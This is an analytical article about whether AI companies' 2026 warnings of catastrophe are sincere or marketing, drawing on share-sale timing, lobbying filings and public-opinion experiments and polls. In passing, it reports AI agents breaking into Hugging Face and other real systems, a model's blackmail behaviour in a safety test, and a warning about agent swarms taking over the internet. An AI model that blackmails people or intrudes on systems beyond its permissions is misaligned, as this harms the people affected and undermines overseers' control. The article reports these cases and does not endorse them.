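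Spending on safety is better evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This seems low for a company that warns about the end of humanity, though some safety work needs talented researchers more than computing power.

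### Do warnings come before share sales?

If the warnings are marketing for investors, they should cluster before the companies raise money. Gary Marcus suspected as much in June, when he said the companies' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

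| Date in 2026 | Warning | Nearest step in raising money |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI and Anthropic discuss AI that improves itself and ways to slow the whole industry | Both announce that they have applied confidentially to list their shares |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on companies to "pace the frontier" | Anthropic's draft prospectus reaches investors and the press later that month |
| 19 November | Amodei promises to take as long as necessary to make models safe | Anthropic's shares begin trading that day |
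| 30 November | Amodei asks for a law; Altman and Greg Brockman ask for shared limits | Anthropic has already sold its shares; OpenAI has not listed |

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because these companies are nearly always about to raise money. If a company raised money every three months and critics counted any warning in the three months before a round, a warning on any day of the year would count. The September essay also came four days after Coxon resigned and two months after the attack on Hugging Face, either of which could have prompted it.

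The last row is the hardest to explain as marketing for the listing. Anthropic had already raised its money by then, and a company that had warned only to sell shares could have stopped. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled in September that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own listing while safety risks were growing. But Anthropic's founders still have a great deal at stake. They sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reported that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes and that the company still needs a lot of cash to expand.

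The record from 2023 is mixed as well. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI four months before the extinction statement, and Anthropic announced a $450 million round a week before it. Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic four months after the statement. A proper test would list every warning a laboratory has issued and check whether warnings were more frequent in the months before it raised money than in other months. No published study seems to have done this.

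### What the companies ask for, and what they lobby for

A company that only wants to look responsible would probably praise regulation in public and resist it in private. Lobbying records are the obvious place to look, since American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise.

The laboratories' spending on lobbying has grown. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in that headline is a watchdog group's total; the filings add up to $5.79 million, and the companies used different accounting methods. Anthropic's spending was still less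 than the $5.1 million Meta spent in a single quarter of 2023. The subjects in the table come from Infobae and from Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

| Company | Public position in autumn 2026 | Lobbying, July to September 2026 | Subjects included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Congress should require testing and let the government block models | $2.11 million | Child safety, export controls, electricity costs of data centres |
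| OpenAI | National safety rules should be mandatory | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight, antitrust protection for sharing information with rivals |
| Nvidia | Alarm is excessive and companies can pace themselves | $2.15 million | Competition policy, quantum computing, export controls |

These records can't settle the question. Exame cautions that listing a subject in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular rule, or whether it got the result it wanted. OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection fits Sacks's complaint that the companies want to form a cartel. It also fits what they say in public, because rivals that agree to slow down together might break competition law.

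Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said in a *Financial Times* report that AI companies have lobbied as much to prevent regulation as to win government support for the industry (summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that the companies had tried and failed to get Congress to ban state AI laws, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

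But AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei attacked a proposed ten-year ban on state rules in the *New York Times* in 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). In March of that year, OpenAI offered to cooperate with the government in return for lighter regulation, according to Exame. They also split over California's safety bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic backed a narrower bill, which OpenAI and Meta welcomed after the governor signed it.

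Political donations show the same division. In 2025 Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave about $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports light national rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's public statements have therefore matched its political activity fairly well. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is newer and does not fit its record well.

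Anthropic's specific proposals reveal more than its general support for regulation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article, gives more detail on the law Amodei proposed in November. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models, and the government could block a model's training as well as its release. This largely answers Stosz's objection from September, because companies could no longer pick any auditor they liked. The law would also restrict Anthropic at least as much as anyone else.

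Amodei was gentler on his company on the question of liability. In September, Townhall had complained that his first essay left the subject out. In the second, according to El Balad, he wrote that liability for harm should depend on fault. A victim would then have to show that the company had been careless. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Any manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer the fault rule, including one that believes its product could cause a catastrophe.

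Laboratories risk little by asking for a law until legislators are ready to pass one. That may change soon, because senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, cites Reuters and reports that companies could challenge such a decision in court. Once the bill has a text, observers will be able to see which exemptions the laboratories' lobbyists request.

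### Which dangers have outsiders confirmed?

A company's motives matter less when other people can check its claim, and how well they can do so depends on the danger.

The warnings about hacking have the best evidence, much of it from outside the laboratories. The British testers found that Claude Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models, and Hugging Face discovered what OpenAI's agents could do before OpenAI admitted the agents were its own. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. Ya Libnan reports that outside experts thought the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group.

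The warning about job losses has less evidence behind it so far. Amodei has warned that AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Olson countered with a survey of 6,000 executives, published in March 2026, in which 90% of businesses reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. The survey is a good reason to doubt that a collapse in employment had already begun, but most of the five-year period Amodei gave has not yet passed.

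Amodei also warned in September that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. People can judge this warning by September 2027 if the companies let outsiders test their best models. Nobody can test a 10% chance of extinction this way, because if humanity survives, both the people who gave that figure and the people who dismissed it can say they were right.

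Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview shows that a warning can be sincere, accurate and profitable at once. Anthropic's researchers appear to have been alarmed by what the model could do. The OpenBSD flaw it found could crash a machine, and the maintainers repaired it, so the flaw was real even if Anthropic's only motive was publicity. Anthropic also got weeks of publicity and a group of large companies that would start paying once their free use ran out.

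### The sceptics have interests too

Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies. In 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser, his firm, Craft Ventures, invested in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned his government role, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. He and the firm say they have sold most of their AI holdings. He left the White House post in March 2026.

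Sacks has been less dismissive of the danger than his best-known phrases suggest. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), in May 2025 he called superintelligence beyond human control one of several "legitimate things to worry about", but said companies were exaggerating it without evidence. More recently, he said that training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, was a "recipe for Frankenstein". In November he predicted that Democrats' AI laws would lead to a surveillance state "turbocharged by superintelligence". This is criti-hype by Vinsel's definition, because Sacks assumes the technology will be enormously powerful and disagrees mainly about who will abuse it.

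Others who reject the warnings also have money in the industry. Ng invests in AI start-ups, which he thinks licensing would hurt. Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI regulation, co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which registered to lobby in 2023, the same year as Anthropic.

Jensen Huang had perhaps the clearest interest of all. He ran Nvidia, which sells the chips that laboratories use to train their models, until he resigned in November 2026 (dpa-AFX, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns; Stock Down 10%*, 2026). A long pause in training would probably have cost Nvidia a great deal in sales. That September, he took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference and agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI. Two months later, Nvidia was among the companies named in Anthropic's plans for a further $26 billion private sale of shares, so it also stood to profit from the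 company giving the warnings.

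## Does the coverage change what the public believes?

Reading about the dangers of AI makes people slightly more worried about them, at least for a few minutes. Experiments show this fairly clearly, because the researchers choose who reads what. Opinion polls are much weaker evidence of whether years of coverage have changed anyone's mind, since over the same years people also started using AI, worried about their jobs and took sides in party politics.

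### Three experiments with headlines

The main test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

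Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, all about existential threats, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in what they read about but not in how it was written.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of reading the headlines about existential threats.

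| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Convincing after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
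| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column corrects for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance, so each result had to meet a stricter threshold.

The first two rows show the clearest result. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. The effect is modest, but the readers saw only five headlines.

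If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the changes in the other rows should be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though this result narrowly failed the stricter test. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, did not replicate this result. Half of the second study's participants were British, so a difference between countries could also explain some of the difference between the two results.

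The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results justify. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results more accurately in the text, where they write that they "do not find consistent evidence" of distraction.

The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, led with a different finding. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Researchers could have learned this from an ordinary poll, without showing anyone a headline.

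People also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd because the end of humanity would be worse than anything else they rated. Perhaps they rated both so high that the scale left no room to separate them, or perhaps few of them took the extreme outcome literally. Either way, such ratings are weak evidence of how people would weigh one danger against another.

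Another limit is that the participants answered straight after reading, and nobody checked whether they felt the same a week later. Newspaper readers see such stories over years, mixed with stories about everyday uses of chatbots, such as writing wedding speeches.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other dangers?

Hoes and Gilardi were testing an accusation that had been popular since 2023. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made similar complaints. Sarah Shoker made a version of the same complaint in September 2026, in remarks that ABC News published.

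Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in steps. It begins with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- more hype about AI, and more investment in it
- technology executives who dominate discussions of policy while asking to regulate themselves
- companies that steer public discussion towards the future
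- political leaders who write laws for future AI

The argument then claims that these effects distract from the harm AI does now.

Swoboda and colleagues found the first effect unproven. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. More money could also pay for work on present harms. On the second, they pointed out that many academics and campaigners had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. These are fair objections, though they mostly show that the argument lacks evidence, and a claim can lack evidence and still be true. (One of the philosophers' co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

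The four effects concern investors, executives, companies and politicians, not what ordinary readers worry about. So Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of the claim that its better-known supporters hadn't quite made, and their result leaves the supporters' version open. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, nevertheless cited the study as showing that the claim "simply is not true". The post also objected to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" in a tweet about the paper, and reasonably took it as a sign that any bias she had was against the paper's result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, was more careful, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

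A person filling in a survey can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but institutions have to divide limited time, money and space between them. A minister can hold only so many meetings, a foundation has a budget and a front page has one lead story. If summit organizers spend an afternoon on the loss of human control, they can't spend it on biased hiring software. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who argued for a focus on present harms in Scientific American in 2023, were particularly worried about research. They wrote that too much of the work behind AI policy came from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding.

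*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, noted that officials took up the subject in 2023. It is less clear that this took attention away from other subjects. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risk were about extreme dangers, and one covered threats to democracy, rights and fairness. But President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed the same week, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said in early 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

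Foundations also kept funding critics of AI's present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, more than any of its earlier grants to the group. That November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for similar causes. This is mild evidence that talk of extinction didn't distract funders from present harms. But we don't know what the foundations would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction, and grants take months to arrange.

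Editors may be the most likely to switch topics, because news depends on novelty and a newspaper can drop a topic overnight. Many switched in September 2026, when the pace of AI development replaced the break-ins as the main story. Nobody seems to have checked whether the number of stories about the break-ins, or about AI in warfare, fell as a result.

### Which warnings make people act?

Campaigners want to know which message would make someone sign a petition or write to a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

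The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each. This forced people to choose, whereas with ratings they can call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did slightly better with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

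But the method measures only relative strength. One message has to come last even if they all move people, so this result is compatible with the finding that headlines about extinction raise concern. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, which means people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written lines about extinction might also have scored higher. Participants judged the messages on a screen, so the test can't show whether anyone would have signed anything. In the campaigners' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics.

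Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything they have lived through. This doesn't easily explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. They answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities, which is plausible, but they can't check it with their message test.

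The researchers have an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation and other groups that want the public to demand rules for AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. They advise talking about jobs and children to build support for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. So at least some people who fear extinction think the way to prevent it is to talk about other concerns, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction argument accuses them of.

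### An hour at Harvard

Headlines are less persuasive than an hour in a room with someone who believes the argument. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what people answered before and after the event.

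Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if the companies faced little interference, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, even though 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys didn't change their answer. Another 29 moved up and six moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

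Newcomers changed their views the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine went up and none went down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two went down and none went up.

This audience was very unlike the public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median answer before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About half of the 180 people in the room didn't complete both surveys, and the rest gave their second answer just after hearing one of the two researchers argue for a high number. There was no comparison group. Still, the pattern by familiarity makes sense, and it suggests that people's first encounter with the argument affects their views more than later ones do. If so, coverage should have had its largest effect in 2023, when the subject was new to most people.

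### Pew's question, 2021 to 2026

The polls fit that guess fairly well. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The percentages below come from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

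| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Prominent AI news since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | (first survey) |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | DALL-E 2; ChatGPT, launched two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure, the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Bletchley Park summit, European AI Act |
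| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Paris summit, Claude Opus 4's blackmail test |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Claude Mythos Preview |

Nearly all the change came in the eight months between the second and third surveys. The share of people who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points, and most of the net increase came from people who had had mixed feelings. Since then the share has stayed within two points, a difference that could easily be chance in surveys of this size. It did not visibly change after the blackmail test, the espionage campaign or Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos.

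The flat stretch may mean that people made up their minds in 2023 and learned nothing new from later warnings. Or the question may be too coarse to detect what changed. Someone who went from mildly uneasy to terrified would have given the same answer both times, as would someone who worried about privacy in 2023 and about extinction in 2026. The question is also about "daily life", and a laboratory's report about a model that attacks browsers has little to do with most people's day.

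The total stayed steady because large shifts in the two parties cancelled each other out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose from 46% to 56%, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. Concern rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans. The laboratories published the same warnings for everyone, so the warnings alone can't explain these opposite shifts. Party politics is a more likely explanation. A Republican president who was close to the industry and impatient with talk of danger took office in January 2025, and by then people may have been basing their view of AI on their view of him.

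Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years and then levelled off, while concern among younger adults kept rising. The figures for people under 30 were 31% in 2021, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026 (Tynes, *Pew*).

### What could explain the jump in 2023?

The jump coincided with a sixfold rise in press coverage of AI and with the best-known warnings. The coverage is therefore a plausible cause, but there are others.

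News and conversation are a more likely explanation for the 2023 jump in concern than people trying the technology and disliking it. In July 2023, Pew found that only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, so most of those who became concerned had never used it. Most people could have known about it only through news and conversation. Tynes reports that the share of adults who use chatbots grew from about a third to about half between 2024 and 2026, while concern rose by one point. More use seems neither to have calmed people nor to have alarmed them.

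Warnings about extinction didn't necessarily cause the rise in concern. The same eight months were full of stories about cheating in schools, fake images and jobs, and a single percentage can't show how much each contributed. Worry about jobs is a strong candidate. Pew found that 71% of Americans in 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%, which fits with their growing concern. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found the same pessimism in a survey of 37 countries.

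Worry about jobs depends partly on the press and the laboratories. Few people have lost a job to AI, so most who expect job losses have read or heard that they are coming, sometimes from Dario Amodei. A graduate who can't find work may blame AI because they have seen that explanation in the news. Pollsters who ask only how people feel therefore can't separate the effects of experience from those of coverage.

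Influence can also run backwards, if editors see that frightened readers click on stories about AI and commission more of them.

A better approach would be to survey the same people shortly before and after an unexpected announcement, and to ask what they had seen about it. Even then, comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would be misleading, because those who were already worried probably follow it more closely.

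### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Pollsters came close to running such a test by accident in September 2026, when they surveyed people within days of Amodei's call to slow down. Their polls measured how worried people were, but only two have an earlier figure for comparison.

The first poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, surveyed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began in March. The rise since August is too small to mean much, because two polls could differ by nearly four points through chance alone if the August sample was about as large. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, so the rise was not small because people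 had missed the news.

The second is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. These figures had changed little since Quinnipiac's poll of 30 March, even though there was more alarming AI news between the two polls than in any earlier half-year. In that time Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the heads of the laboratories publicly warned about their own products.

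Newspapers and websites reported more on levels of public concern. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13 to 15 September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

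Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll. The poll shows a majority only if people who chose "moderate" risk are included, and their answer doesn't mean they are terrified. "Now" suggests a change, which a single poll can't show. The summary under the headline added that most Americans were accepting what AI leaders said about the danger, but the poll figures don't show where people got the idea.

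The gap between the 73% who were concerned and the 37% who saw at least a significant risk comes mostly from the wording. People can reasonably be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire. In an earlier poll, from July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, and 70% did, as Kestin and Soares note. A year later, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. The 70% and 73% figures can't be read as a trend, because the first question was about global priorities and the second about personal concern.

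Questions about slowing AI down varied even more. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the result for NORC, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the full breakdown.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
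|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pausing development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether a slowdown would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Four options for what companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop until somebody can evaluate safety |

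The share of Americans who want AI to slow down is 48% or 77%, depending on the poll. The sensible summary is that far more people want AI to slow down than speed up, and that support falls when the alternative is a full stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey from the same week, stated this conclusion in its headline.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own. Respondents chose human misuse by 52% to 33%, and CBS News found the same order. Both polls came after a summer of stories about agents that had broken into real systems. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody".

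### Do people trust the companies that warn them?

The coverage hardly changes what the public believes. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, with only 3% having a lot, and 45% had none. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Roughly three-quarters of Americans share the fear that the laboratories' leaders have expressed, and a similar proportion don't trust those leaders. This makes it less likely that people worry because the laboratories tell them to. They may have got the worry from films, scientists, friends or news about jobs. Or they may believe the companies on this one subject, because the warnings seem to go against the companies' interests.

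If the warnings were meant to make the companies look responsible, the polls show little sign that they had worked by the end of September. But without an earlier answer to the same question, we can't say whether trust had fallen, risen or always been this low. A Seismic Foundation survey of five countries in June 2025 was less lopsided, with 42% saying AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% saying they did. Because that survey included four European countries and worded its question differently, comparing it with the Quinnipiac poll doesn't show that trust declined.

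### Concern is not priority

People can be very concerned about AI and still not think about it when they vote. In the same five-country survey of about 2,000 people per country, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. Yet around 60% of people in surveys like this one say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who report these results, add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. There were very few searches for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

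That last pattern is suggestive because it links a particular kind of story with people looking for a remedy. It is a single case, and other events that month may have contributed. But it fits with the message test, in which messages about harm to children did well and messages about extinction did badly.

The polls of autumn 2026 don't show whether AI had become a top priority for Americans, because they didn't compare it with other issues, such as the price of food. The AP-NORC poll compared only goals for AI. About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half thought it was highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China. The Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying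 ahead of the rest of the world. Safety was preferred by 73% to 23%, so most people seem to reject the race frame.

People's concern also depends on what the AI is doing. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. But people were generally open to AI doing paperwork and translation, especially if a human checked the results. Pew published the survey on 29 October, after the September warnings, but people answered it in June, so it can't show any effect of those warnings.

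Agenda-setting research would predict that heavy coverage affects how important people think an issue is more than what they think about it. The natural test is an open question like the one Gallup has asked for decades, in which people name the country's most important problem in their own words. McCombs and Shaw asked a similar question in Chapel Hill. If AI rose in such answers after September 2026 and fell as the coverage faded, that would be better evidence of the press's influence than any of the percentages of people who say they are concerned.

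Politicians did start to treat AI as an election issue that year. Pew reported that candidates in the November midterms were debating data centres, regulation and jobs, and the Los Angeles Times also singled out data centres. Most of these are things that voters can see for themselves or imagine happening to them.
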